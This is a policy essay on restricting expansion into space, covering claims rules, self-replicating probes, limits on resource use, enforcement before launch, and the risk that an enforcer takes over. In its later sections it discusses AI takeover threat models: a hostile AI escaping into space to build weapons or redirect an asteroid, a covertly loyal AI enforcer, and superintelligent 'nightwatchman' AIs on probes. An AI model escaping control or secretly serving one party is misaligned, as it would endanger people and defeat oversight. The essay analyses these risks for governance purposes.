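This rule is a form of effective occupation with deadlines. It makes sense for communications, because a working satellite serves customers and an unused filing gets in other operators' way. But the same milestones for stars would require a claimant to build as quickly as possible, which an expansion ban is supposed to prevent. An unused claim to a distant star does very little harm, since hardly anyone else could use the star for a long time.

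### Tests for a cosmic claims rule

The simplest way to assess a proposed rule is to ask how much more a power would get by starting a year earlier. That depends mostly on what a power must do to earn a claim.

1. **Arrival.** If the first probe to reach a star secures it, everyone has to launch early and keep building faster probes in case a rival overtakes them.
2. **Presence.** Requiring industry on the spot stops people from claiming places they can't use. But self-replicating probes could meet almost any such requirement, so the test would be easiest for the actors a ban most needs to restrain. Safety zones around lunar bases raise a milder version of the problem if they last long enough to become exclusive.
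3. **Notice.** Filing wastes little, but one government could file for every star in the catalogue in an afternoon. Governments should require notice of planned launches, since it gives others time to object, without granting any territory in return for it.
4. **Restraint.** A power keeps its share by waiting and loses it by launching early. Its share must then depend on something it can't increase by racing, such as its population on a date already past.

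The date matters because people respond to rules they expect. Lueck and Miceli describe fishing quotas based on past catches and pollution permits based on past emissions, both of which reward whoever was there first. If governments announced that shares of the asteroids would depend on mining activity in 2035, companies would mine as much as they could by then, even at a loss. The Berlin rules had a similar bias because they exempted territory a power had already taken.

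The International Telecommunication Union provides a modest example of rewarding restraint. In some frequency bands, governments have reserved capacity for every country, including those with no satellites, so a country doesn't lose its place by waiting.

A rule that settles only part of the division can still reduce the waste. If five equal rivals agreed in advance on how to divide 90% of a prize of 100, and competed for the rest, in the contest model they would together spend 8 instead of 80. This depends on all five believing that any rival that moved early would lose its share and whatever it had seized. If a violator could keep what it took, the rivals would again have reason to race for the whole 100.

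## Drawing the line between permitted space industry and prohibited expansion

An agreement that takes away a power's share for starting early has to define what counts as starting. Too narrow a definition would let someone build an unbeatable position without breaking the ban, but if the definition is too broad, it would stop mines, satellites and scientific missions that threaten nobody, and the countries that run them would have a good reason to stay out of the agreement.

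### What published proposals would forbid

MacAskill's suggestions for Forethought include several options for restricting the use of space resources. Governments could ban anyone from owning or using "certain types or quantities" of these resources, or require multilateral approval first. The restrictions could apply to the number of objects in orbit, to resources elsewhere in the solar system, or to resources beyond it. They could take effect immediately or only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, or the growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of Earth's.

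The closest to usable wording is a clause MacAskill would add to any new space law or treaty, requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system and for any claim to own resources there. An alternative version would allow such travel only if it was verified to be for science and not for acquiring resources. MacAskill thinks an advocate might get this accepted "without much pushback".

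The 1% trigger needs a better definition. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) puts the space economy at $323 billion, using a 2016 industry report. That was between 0.4% and 0.5% of world output, and much of it came from services such as satellite television. Growth in satellite broadband sales could therefore set off the trigger. Counting only industry that uses material or sunlight in space would avoid this, but it might leave little time to act. If such industry doubled every year while Earth's economy barely grew, it would go from 1% of Earth's economy to 100% in under seven years.

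Peppiatt's list of irreversible steps includes self-replicating probes, probes that carry microbes to seed life in other star systems, and independent colonies that can expand further. It leaves settlement within the solar system open.

More recently, in November 2026, researchers called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon, as reported in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026). They fear that a rush could irreversibly damage the lunar environment and obscure scientifically valuable material. Governments now opposing seabed mining have similar concerns. Such a moratorium would block even a small lunar ice mine but would not restrict exploitation of the asteroids or the Sun.

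Older proposals of this kind usually cite the US Wilderness Act or the Antarctic Treaty as precedents, according to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025). They hold that people have a duty to protect planets and moons. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell made a similar appeal in July 2026 at the Royal Astronomical Society's *NAM 2026 Debate* (2026), asking whether the whole solar system is "up for grabs" or will have nature and science reserves.

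### Six tests and seven cases

These proposals rely on several different tests, which a drafter could use separately or together. In their simplest forms, they are:

- Place: no craft may leave the solar system.
- Copying: no machine may build copies of itself from local material.
- Quantity: no owner may collect more power in space than humanity uses today, about 2×10^13 watts.
- Purpose: only scientific projects may go ahead.
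- Reversibility: nobody may take a step that can't be undone.
- Access: nobody may make it much harder for others to do the same thing later.

The quantity limit is only an example, chosen to make the comparison possible.

| | Place | Copying | Quantity | Purpose | Reversibility | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager-type probe | Bans | Allows | Allows | Allows | Bans | Allows |
| Gram-scale light sail | Bans | Allows | Allows | Allows | Bans | Allows |
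| Asteroid mine | Allows | Allows | Allows | Bans | Bans | Depends on site |
| Orbital data centres | Allows | Allows | Allows for now | Bans | Depends on altitude | Depends on number |
| Lunar factory that copies itself | Allows | Bans | Allows at first | Bans | Unclear | Depends on size |
| Swarm capturing 0.1% of sunlight | Allows | Depends how built | Bans | Bans | Unclear | Unclear |
| Self-replicating probe "for science" | Bans | Bans | Depends on speed | Allows | Bans | Bans |

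Most supporters of a ban would want to stop the science probe and allow the first four projects. Those who worry about control of the Sun would also want to stop the swarm. The lunar factory is a hard case. No single test gives all of these answers.

### Leaving the solar system

A ban based on location would also cover harmless spacecraft. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would need some 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. It can't build anything or stop anywhere. Breakthrough Starshot proposed using lasers to push sails weighing a few grams to a fifth of the speed of light. These would reach the nearest star in decades but fly straight past it.

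Exempting craft under ten grams would allow laser-driven sails and still prohibit the 30-gram replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. But they only assumed that weight, and someone might eventually build a replicator light enough to be exempt. The laser is also a problem, because one that can push a sail may be able to push something heavier.

The edge of the solar system is hard to define. Voyager 1 has passed the point where the solar wind gives way to interstellar gas, but it won't leave the Oort cloud, the Sun's most distant comets, for tens of thousands of years. It would be simpler to apply the rule before launch, to any craft whose planned path would escape the Sun's gravity.

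The place test's more serious weakness is that it allows both the lunar factory and the swarm, so it would not restrain an actor who set out to control the Sun first.

### Machines that copy themselves

Restricting self-replication would directly address the cause of runaway growth, but it would also affect plans for the Moon. KTU's *How to govern lunar industrialization* predicts that large-scale infrastructure there will be possible within a decade or two, including ice mines, railways and plants that turn lunar soil into building material. Some of those plants could eventually make parts for more plants.

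Suppose a lunar factory makes 99% of its own mass and imports the rest, mostly computer chips, from Earth. A strict definition of self-replication would not cover it, although a new 500-tonne factory would need only five tonnes of imports. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) counts about 145 Starship launches a year that have approval or clearance. At 150 tonnes each, they could carry enough parts for 2.2 million tonnes of new factories a year. That is a lot of industry, but at that rate the factories would take 460 years to reach the mass of an asteroid one kilometre across. A fully self-replicating machine that doubled every year would reach that mass in 21 years.

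A ban could allow machines in space to partly copy themselves, as long as an essential component, such as computer chips, still had to come from Earth. Growth would then depend on launches instead of compounding by itself. This would stop working once anyone could make chips in space, and until then it would give a lot of power to whoever controlled the rockets.

A literal ban on anything that copies itself would also cover every crewed mission, because humans and the bacteria they carry reproduce. To exempt people, the rule should refer to machines that build machines, with a separate clause for Peppiatt's microbe-carrying probes.

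### The one-eighth rule

Elvis and Milligan propose the best-developed limit on quantity, which is that humanity use "no more than one-eighth of the exploitable materials of the Solar System" while economic growth remains exponential. The rest would become wilderness, which people could visit and study but not use as a resource. The exploitable total excludes the Sun's material, and might also exclude Jupiter's if its gravity makes the planet impractical to mine.

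The limit is one-eighth because people notice exponential growth too late. Once use reaches one-eighth, three more doublings would use everything. At 3.5% growth a year, use doubles about every 20 years, which leaves about 60 years to change to an economy that needs no new material.

Elvis and Milligan estimate that this point is 400 years away, based on iron in the main asteroid belt. An eighth of that iron is more than a million times the 82 billion tonnes in Earth's known reserves, and a millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. But the estimate starts from the amount of iron that people now mine on Earth. Nobody mines iron in space, so the wait would be longer at the same growth rate.

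With faster growth, there is much less time:

| Growth | Doubling time | From today's iron output to one-eighth | From one-eighth to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | 20 years | 400 years | 60 years |
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 146 years | 22 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 20 years | 3 years |
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 months | 12 years | 21 months |

Three years is far too short for a negotiation like the one over the seabed, where the treaty took 27 years to agree and bring into force. To get a chosen amount of notice, a drafter would have to set the limit at

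share of material = 2^(−N/D)

where N is the notice wanted and D is the doubling time, both in years. With N = 60 and D = 20, this gives one-eighth. For 27 years' notice at one doubling a year, the limit would be about 22 billion tonnes of the asteroid belt, or roughly 22 asteroids a kilometre across. For 60 years' notice, it would be less than three tonnes.

Elvis and Milligan avoid setting the limit much earlier because small errors in the growth rate compound. A limit set many doublings in advance could produce false alarms, and people might stop taking it seriously. This objection is reasonable at 3.5% growth, but much weaker if a later limit would give only three years' notice.

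More distant material wouldn't extend growth by much. Elvis and Milligan expect the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, to add about 60 years at 3.5% growth and the Oort cloud another 80. By their own tonnages, the Oort cloud has 2,000 times as much iron as the asteroid belt, not the 200 times they state, so the total added should be about 220 years. At one doubling a year, it would be only 11 years, and a craft might take longer than that to reach the Oort cloud.

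Elvis and Milligan would let heavy use in one sector be offset by restraint in another, rather than apply the one-eighth limit to every object. They would measure use of planets and large moons by surface area and use of asteroids mostly by mass. Material from a place worth protecting, such as the dwarf planet Ceres, might count double. They admit that companies would lobby for convenient measures. Miners of a resource near the surface, for example, would prefer a limit based on mass, because they could strip a large area without removing much of the total. Elvis and Milligan would accept some of this to avoid concentrating authority, and they doubt that any central body could control the whole solar system.

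Applying the rule also requires knowing what resources the solar system contains. At about 15 planetary missions a decade, visiting each of its nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years. The rule's proponents want a full inventory in about 40 years, but if iron output doubled every year, industry could go from today's level to the rule's limit in about 20.

The one-eighth rule has a bigger gap as a ban on expansion. It limits humanity's total use but not any one owner's share, so a first mover could take the whole eighth. It might even permit someone to take Mercury apart to build a complete Dyson swarm, because Mercury has only about 5% of the combined mass of the solar system's rocky planets and large moons, excluding Earth. Elvis and Milligan were trying to prevent exhaustion, and their rule is much better suited to that than to preventing domination.

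### Purpose and reversibility

A scientific exemption would protect Voyager and the light sail, but it could also permit the most dangerous craft on the list. A probe that built a telescope at every star it visited would be doing science, but it would need mines and factories. Once it had them, its owner or a later government could send it new instructions. The first version of MacAskill's clause would require international agreement for such a probe, but the second might allow it if whoever verified its purpose didn't count building copies as acquiring resources. The exemption should therefore cover only craft that can't copy themselves.

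Purpose is an even worse test inside the solar system. Nearly all ordinary industry exists to acquire or use something, so a rule that allowed only science would ban a small mine and a communications satellite along with the swarm.

Reversibility is closer to what worries people about probes, but it is much too strict if taken literally. Nobody can recall Voyager or reassemble a mined asteroid. Peppiatt avoids the first problem by applying the test only to settlement. Small irreversible changes can still matter for other reasons. The European Science Foundation has studied, for the European Space Agency, ways to protect the Moon's most pristine environments, where contamination could destroy evidence that exists nowhere else. That is a different harm from losing the chance to bargain over the stars.

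The swarm shows the opposite problem. Its owner could switch off, move or recycle the collectors, so the swarm isn't physically permanent, but it might become politically permanent long before completion because nobody else would be strong enough to make the owner give it up. A more useful test is whether others could still undo a step against its owner's wishes. The asteroid mine passes this test, while the finished swarm fails. A self-copying lunar factory passes at first but fails at some point as it grows, so somebody would have to keep checking it.

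### Orbital data centres and access for others

The access test comes closest to the purpose of a ban, but it is hard to apply to orbital data centres, which would run AI on sunlight collected in space. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, approved up to a million of them for SpaceX's Starmind network. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX had described the project as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use its star's full power.

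Other American companies have applied too. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) lists plans for 88,000 satellites from Starcloud, 51,600 from Blue Origin and 20,000 from Cowboy Space. The largest Chinese plan it lists is for 2,800. About 15,000 working satellites of all kinds were in orbit in May 2026.

Starmind's power use would be tiny compared with the Sun's output. SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which it says would require thousands of launches annually. Starship had reached orbit twice by the start of December, and Canales, who used to work for a company that opposed the application, expects a pilot fleet at most. Even if SpaceX met its goal, it would take 200 years to match humanity's present energy use and nearly four trillion years to capture 0.1% of the Sun's output. If capacity started at 100 gigawatts and doubled every year, it would pass the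 first mark after about 8 years and the second after about 42. A quantity limit can safely leave Starmind unrestricted today, as long as the limit takes effect before such exponential growth gets far.

Access could become a problem much sooner. Many of the companies want orbits that follow the line between day and night, where satellites get almost continuous sunlight. Shi and Christensen warn that approving such large networks without thorough analysis could restrict access for others. They also point out that rules for individual satellites don't control the total risk. If a million satellites only just met a standard of 99% successful disposal, 10,000 dead ones would remain. If each had a one-in-1,000 risk of collision, there would be about 1,000 collisions.

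Altitude affects how long the damage would last, because air drag clears lower orbits sooner. Canales reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 kilometres, although SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites higher. The FCC also postponed a decision on leaving dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun.

The Moon has a similar shortage of good sites. *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology* (Mehta, 2026) lists Chinese, American, European and Indo-Japanese missions heading for the same few degrees around the south pole. The area within five degrees of the pole is 0.2% of the Moon's surface. Under a limit of one-eighth of the lunar surface, one company could occupy that whole area and use less than a sixtieth of its allowance.

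But measuring access by what remains can also mislead regulators. A swarm capturing 0.1% of sunlight would leave 99.9% for everyone else, yet a rival might still be unable to collect it safely. Regulators have to consider whether others could realistically use what is left, which makes the test harder to express as a number.

### A bright line or a licence

A bright-line rule is cheaper for ordinary industry because a company can check whether a project is allowed before spending anything on it. A ban on sending self-copying machines out of the solar system would cost today's companies almost nothing, but banning them everywhere would cost more because it might rule out the cheapest way to build on the Moon. Any fixed numerical limit also encourages people to stay just below it, or to divide one project among several owners.

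A licensing body can consider the lunar factory's design, size and location, but companies have to wait for its decision. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 and got its answer nearly ten months later. For a project with $10 billion already committed and a 10% cost of capital, that wait would cost more than $800 million. If an international body took five years, the cost would be about $6 billion, and companies would also worry that a rival government might block them for political reasons.

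A licensing body can also leave important effects out of its decisions. The FCC said that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). It declined an environmental review, which lawyers had been debating since a July petition asked the FCC to pause orbital data center applications (Morgan Lewis, *For Orbital Data Centers, NEPA Could Be the Next Frontier*, 2026). Shi and Christensen think existing procedures focus on radio interference and may not adequately address crowding or access. They also describe a long-standing gap in American authority over new kinds of space activity, which the Commerce Department has so far tried to fill with a voluntary certificate.

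Licences can push companies to build faster, as the ITU's milestones do. SpaceX must launch one Starmind satellite by November 2033, 10% of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. It had asked the FCC to waive such deadlines. Governments might have to suspend them under an expansion ban.

Governments could combine the two approaches. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) adopted "bright-line criteria" for when an application serves the public interest, with fuller review in exceptional circumstances. Shi and Christensen suggest partial grants and phased authorisation for very large networks, so a company would have to show that the first stage worked before building the next. Approval in stages would suit a lunar factory whose risks depend on how far it grows.

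An expansion ban could prohibit sending any self-copying machine out of the solar system without international agreement, whatever its stated purpose. Voyager-type probes and light sails could still leave. Within the solar system, most projects would need only their usual national licence. A self-copying factory would need international approval at each stage of growth. Any owner who wanted to collect more than a fixed amount of power, including power collected by its affiliates, would also need international approval.

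If the limit were humanity's present energy use, an owner who reached it would still be 34 doublings away from capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output. Those doublings would take 34 years at one a year, or about 20 years at one every seven months. But an owner at the limit would already have as much energy in space as everyone uses on Earth, which might be enough to dominate them. A limit of a tenth of human energy use would be safer, and SpaceX could still add 100 gigawatts a year for 20 years before it needed approval.

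## Enforcing the ban before launch

Limits on power and on self-copying machines will only restrain an actor who expects others to notice a violation and stop it in time, which for a fast interstellar probe means before launch.

### Why a departed probe is out of reach

A probe moving at half the speed of light would reach Neptune's distance from the Sun in about eight hours, and one at 99% in about four. Such a probe might weigh one kilogram, while most working satellites weigh between 100 and 1,000, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). American systems track debris in low Earth orbit down to roughly the size of a softball, according to Big Think, but low orbit extends only about 1,000 kilometres up. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the echo from a softball at Neptune's distance would be about 4×10^26 times fainter than from one at 1,000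 kilometres.

Even if the enforcer knew the probe's exact path, it would need something faster to hit the probe. Suppose it fires a laser one hour after launch. If the probe travels at half the speed of light, the laser reaches it an hour later, between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn. But if the probe travels at 99% of the speed of light, the laser takes 99 hours to reach it, and by then the probe is 24 times as far away as Neptune. At that distance, a beam from a mirror one kilometre across would have spread to about 260 kilometres wide, so hardly any of it would hit the probe.

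### The energy of a fast launch

The minimum energy needed to launch a craft of mass m at speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

The table applies this to one kilogram, excluding launcher losses and braking fuel. The power column assumes a ten-minute push. The last column shows how long a pursuer capable of 99% of light speed could wait and still reach the nearest star first.

| Speed | Energy | Equivalent in TNT | Power | Time to spare |
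|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | 1.4×10^8 J | 35 kg | 240 kW | 75,000 years |
| 1% of light speed | 4.5×10^12 J | 1.1 kilotons | 7.5 GW | 420 years |
| 10% | 4.5×10^14 J | 110 kilotons | 750 GW | 38 years |
| 50% | 1.4×10^16 J | 3.3 megatons | 23 TW | 4 years |
| 99% | 5.5×10^17 J | 130 megatons | 910 TW | None |

Pushing one kilogram to half light speed in ten minutes would take slightly more than the 20 terawatts of power humanity uses. The real figure would be higher because a probe that has to stop must also carry fuel for braking. By the braking equation in *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a one-kilogram replicator that stops from half light speed with a fusion rocket has to weigh about 100 kilograms at launch, which raises the minimum launch energy to the equivalent of about 330 megatons of TNT.

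A longer push needs less power but larger equipment. Spread over a day, the same one-kilogram launch takes 160 gigawatts, but the craft ends the push one and a half times as far away as Neptune. Keeping infrared laser light on a sail 100 metres wide at that distance would take an array of mirrors about 170 kilometres across.

In *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails with the Roman, Rubin and Euclid*, Guillochon and Loeb (2026) find a similar trade-off for slower sails travelling between planets. An optical launcher could in principle be only 20 to 100 metres across, but the light leaving it would be about 100,000 times as intense as in published designs. They also consider launchers 10 to 40 kilometres across. Any of these launchers would be hard to build unnoticed near Earth.

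The total energy is much less of an obstacle than the power. An owner at the suggested limit of a tenth of human energy use could store enough energy for the launch at half the speed of light in about two hours, or for the one at 99% in just over three days. A power limit alone therefore can't prevent fast launches, and inspectors would also need to look for large lasers and energy stores.

They would have to find these during construction. According to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022), a launch laser fires for only seconds to minutes, after which the beam is wider than the sail and the light that misses it is visible across interstellar distances. By the time anyone saw this light, it would be too late to stop the launch. They might not even see it, since *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that a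 beam that matched the sail perfectly would leak no light.

Rockets are a possible exception, because they carry their energy with them. By Sandberg's equation, a ten-tonne fusion craft could bring one kilogram to half light speed and stop it again without a giant laser. Judging by Robert Zubrin's analysis, described in *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022), its exhaust might be visible from hundreds of light years away, but again only after departure. Nobody has built such an engine, but if someone did, inspectors would have to treat the engine itself as a launcher.

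### Slow craft that become fast ones

Slow launches are much easier to miss, since any space agency could send a kilogram out of the solar system at Voyager's speed. But the enforcer would have far longer to correct the mistake. If a craft left for the nearest star at 1% of light speed, an enforcer who discovered it four centuries later could still get there first. This suggests that monitors have to catch nearly every fast launcher but can miss some slow craft.

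That reasoning fails if the slow craft can build a fast launcher when it arrives. Sandberg gives an example in which one group controls 80% of the solar system's resources and travels 200 light years at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. A poorer group can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. If it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then dashes for the target, it arrives after 214 years. It has to gather for at least seven years but no more than about 40.

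Sandberg assumes that the group can use new resources immediately, though he and Stuart Armstrong had earlier estimated a delay of about 40 years. That delay would make the poorer group lose this race, but it would hardly matter in a race to another galaxy, because the trip takes millions of years.

An enforcer's deadline is therefore when the slow craft finishes its first launcher, long before it could reach a distant galaxy. A craft travelling at 10% of light speed would reach the nearest star after about 42 years and might be launching fast probes 40 years later. If it stopped among the outer comets instead, it might need only the 40 years of building.

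Overtaking a slow craft also requires somebody to have a fast launcher, know where the craft is going, and still care, and few institutions have lasted 400 years. So the limit on such a craft should depend on its cargo. Monitors can be relaxed about a craft like Voyager, but a self-copying machine needs nearly the same control at any speed.

### What inspectors could watch

**Launch sites** are the easiest place to begin. Only 14 organisations successfully launched more than one orbital-class rocket in 2025, six of them Chinese and four American, according to the venture capital firm a16z. Missile-warning satellites can already detect the heat of a large rocket, but not what it carries. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate that would check payloads at launch sites to keep weapons out of space. Governments never created it, and they would still have reservations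 about letting foreigners examine spy satellites, although an inspector looking for self-copying machinery might not need to see everything.

Inspecting Earth's launch sites will stop being enough once factories elsewhere can build rockets.

**Large lasers** would be easy to spot because of their size, but they have other uses, such as beaming power to spacecraft. Inspectors would need to know how much power a laser could deliver and how tightly it could focus, and its owner might treat both facts as military secrets.

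**Factories on the Moon and asteroids** are already subject to inspection under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, which opens all stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on celestial bodies to representatives of other parties on a reciprocal basis. Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that both sides can consult and take safety precautions. The article would cover a self-copying factory on the Moon, but not collectors orbiting the Sun, a laser in open space or a plant on Earth.

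As far as anyone knows, no country has used Article XII to inspect another's equipment. A country needs its own transport to reach the equipment, so at first only the leading space powers could use the right to inspect. A ban should guarantee transport for inspectors.

Older agreements on Earth go further. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets observers enter any station at any time, and governments have regularly used this right. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This is a closer precedent for a lunar factory, where inspectors could check whether its output was metal for sale or another factory. But the missile inspections depended on each rival having something the other wanted to inspect.

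**Flows of material** are harder to control. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month. It can do this because plutonium is scarce and dangerous to handle. Iron, rock and sunlight are everywhere, so a similar system would have to track something scarcer, such as the computer chips that factories in space still had to import.

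Looking at an asteroid from a distance may not help much. Ellery considers what traces alien probes might have left in the solar system and concludes that their mining would be difficult to tell from natural processes.

**Heat** is the most dependable sign of a large project, because nearly all the energy that collectors absorb eventually leaves as heat. At 20% efficiency and Earth's distance from the Sun, generating one gigawatt would require collectors with the area of a disc two kilometres across. Generating a tenth of human energy use would require a disc nearly 100 kilometres across. According to Ellery, a full swarm would glow most strongly at infrared wavelengths of 10 to 20 micrometres. Astronomers have searched for such a glow around other stars without finding a swarm, but dust can look similar. Inspectors could use heat to locate a project, but they would still have to find out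 what the energy was for.

Nuclear inspectors have missed violations even on Earth, where sites are much easier to reach. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been pursuing nuclear weapons at undeclared sites while they regularly visited the declared ones. Inspectors covering the solar system would have far more places to search.

### The chance of concealment

Jordan Stone puts the chance that somebody could secretly build up a Dyson swarm at roughly 20%, but his estimate doesn't assume a dedicated inspectorate. Inspectors should lower the chance, though nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

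The builders would have to escape notice every year. If monitors have a chance q of finding the project in any year, the chance that it stays hidden for n years is

(1 − q)^n

A hidden project would have to double 11 times to grow from one gigawatt to a tenth of human energy use. If it doubled once a year, monitors with only a 20% chance of detecting it each year would leave it a 9% chance of staying hidden. If industry doubled every seven months, the growth would take 6.4 years and the project's chance of staying hidden would rise to 24%. Monitors with a 50% chance of detecting it each year would reduce that to about 1%.

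These figures could be too pessimistic, because a project gets easier to see as it grows, or too optimistic, because monitors who overlook a site one year may overlook it the next for the same reason. Several independent monitoring systems would help more than repeated searches with one.

### Whether law can follow settlers

Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, consider how police would fare against criminals fleeing through deep space, and how powerful groups might restrain weaker ones. They assume that settlers can expand their manufacturing using whatever material they reach, and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. Any reasonably large spacefaring group could then escape fairly easily, probably by fleeing at a significant fraction of light speed or by expanding in all directions to claim as much as possible. A powerful group could expand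 in all directions beforehand, leaving nobody anywhere to escape to.

An enforcer can't use that last method without doing what the ban prohibits.

Cosmic expansion could make some escapes permanent. By Ord's figures, if a fugitive left at nearly light speed a year ahead of equally fast pursuers, it could choose among about three galaxies that the pursuers could never reach. The lost territory would hardly matter, and nothing the fugitive sent from there could get back to threaten Earth, but the escape would matter a great deal to anyone worried about what the fugitive might do to minds it created there.

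Sandberg's later paper is more favourable to the pursuers. If everyone can see what everyone else is doing, the group with more resources wins by sending probes of the same mass to the same places faster. A weaker group might concentrate on a few targets, but the stronger one can do the same if it finds out in time. The stronger group loses its advantage if it is taken by surprise, or once both sides' probes travel as fast as probes can go. At that speed, each extra launch adds another chance of winning.

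But reaching a star first is different from governing the people who settle there, and Sandberg concludes that coordination cannot be enforced over large distances.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes requiring every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI that would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony. The AI would enforce a short code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe and don't create astronomical suffering. It would also stop new probes from leaving without a copy of itself. Otherwise, the colonists would govern themselves.

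This would solve much of the distance problem, because the nightwatchman could act before a violation instead of punishing it millions of years later. Forethought acknowledges that the arrangement would be a lock-in and would require extensive surveillance. It would also make every colony vulnerable to the same flaw. Using different designs makes it less likely that every colony is flawed, but more likely that at least one is. If each of five designs had an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all were flawed would be one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one was flawed would rise to about 5%. One rogue colony might be enough to cause a disaster.

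The idea depends on whether anyone can prove that the AI will enforce only the agreed code. Forethought expects such proofs to be possible eventually, and would probably oppose the idea without them. Changing the code would also be slow, since a colony 100 light years away would hear about a new rule a century after the vote.

A nightwatchman can't replace enforcement before launch, because anyone breaking the ban would leave it off the probe. It would be more useful as a requirement for getting permission to launch. Designing one would take time, which is another reason to delay launches.

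### An enforcer that breaks the ban

An enforcer would need monitors throughout the solar system, fast craft, and weapons that could stop a launch. This equipment would also make it better prepared than anyone else to expand first. The country that dominated launches would be the easiest to appoint as enforcer, but it would probably also be the hardest to restrain.

Suppose five equal powers have each been promised 20% of space, and one of them enforces the ban. If the enforcer cares only about its expected share and would lose everything by trying and failing, it gains by breaking the ban whenever its chance of taking everything is above 20%. Now suppose the enforcer can't use force unless four of the five powers agree. Those four have already been promised 80% between them, so they gain by conspiring only if their chance of success is above 80%.

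But any two powers could then block enforcement, so a violator would need only one ally. Requiring three votes to block would make this harder, but three conspirators would gain from any plan with more than a 60% chance of success. Excluding the accused from the vote would help against violators, though it would also give conspirators a reason to accuse someone falsely.

A ban could make false accusations harder by having one body do the monitoring and another control the weapons, and by giving every member access to all the data. The enforcer's own sites should get the same inspections. These measures would reveal an attempted takeover sooner, but they wouldn't stop one if the enforcer were already stronger than everyone else.

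An AI enforcer might be less likely than a government to abuse its position, but that would also be hard to prove. Members would have to trust whoever built it, and an AI secretly loyal to one member could be worse than an openly national enforcer.

### An enforcer that falls behind

A weak enforcer is less tempting to misuse, but a violator might become more powerful than it. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes how this could happen. Police forces, armies and governments might control defensive AI systems that they never allow to expand into space. A hostile AI could then escape and use resources in space to build a laser with a beam wider than Earth or redirect a large asteroid at the planet. According to the essay, defenders must mobilise enough resources to beat any weapon that someone could build from the remaining resources.

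If taken literally, that rule would defeat the purpose of a ban, because defenders would have to industrialise much of the solar system to keep others from doing it. A more modest rule is enough if the enforcer acts early. It needs to beat only what the violator can build before someone stops it, roughly

starting size × 2^(time to detect and respond ÷ doubling time)

For a violator that starts with one gigawatt, this gives:

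| Doubling time | Size after 1 year | Size after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 GW | 32 GW |
| 7 months | 3.3 GW | 380 GW |
| 1 month | 4,100 GW | Three times the Sun's output |

The last entry is physically impossible, which means that the violator would run out of material or sunlight before the enforcer arrived.

A commenter on the essay argues that the defender may not need to match the violator, because large, thin structures in space are fragile and Earth could easily wreck one with a projectile. The commenter expects Earth to have the advantage early on and lose it as industry in space grows. The essay's author tends to agree, but replies that an AI further out might gather enough resources before anyone could stop it.

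Faster detection allows a smaller enforcer, which would be less likely to take over. If industry doubles once a year, cutting the response time from five years to one reduces the force needed 16-fold. Members should spend heavily on monitoring before they spend on weapons. They could also keep the enforcer's reserve small and let it grow only after a confirmed violation, but it would then start behind the violator and have to grow faster.

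If industry can double every month, this balance probably breaks down. Inspectors who took a year to find a one-gigawatt factory and respond would face an industry using a fifth as much energy as humanity does now. They would therefore have to prevent the first unauthorised self-copying factory from starting, which would mean inspecting payloads on Earth while rockets from Earth were still the only way to get one into space.

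## Choosing between a ban, an agreed division and open competition

An enforcer strong enough to uphold a ban might use that strength to take everything, so a ban has to do better than alternatives that require less enforcement. Governments could let anyone capable of expanding do so, or they could agree in advance how to divide the resources and then let each party collect its share.

| | Open competition | Prior division | Expansion ban |
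|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | Little fuel, but possibly a lot of fighting, defence and haste | Little, if governments fix shares before anyone races | Very little, unless it also stops industry near Earth |
| Fairness | Favours whoever is strongest at the start | Depends on how governments allot shares | Same rule for everyone, but no decision on shares |
| Room for different values | Wide if many groups start level, narrow if one wins | Wide if many groups get shares | Wide while it lasts, unless the enforcer takes over |
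| Enforcer | None | Has to stop parties from taking more than their share | Has to stop every prohibited launch |
| If one party defects | It breaks no rule, and others speed up | It may take other parties' shares | It may take everything while others wait |

### The case for open competition

Open competition gives nobody power over every launch, so it avoids the risk that an enforcer becomes a permanent tyranny. People alive now might also benefit sooner, since they wouldn't have to wait for a treaty.

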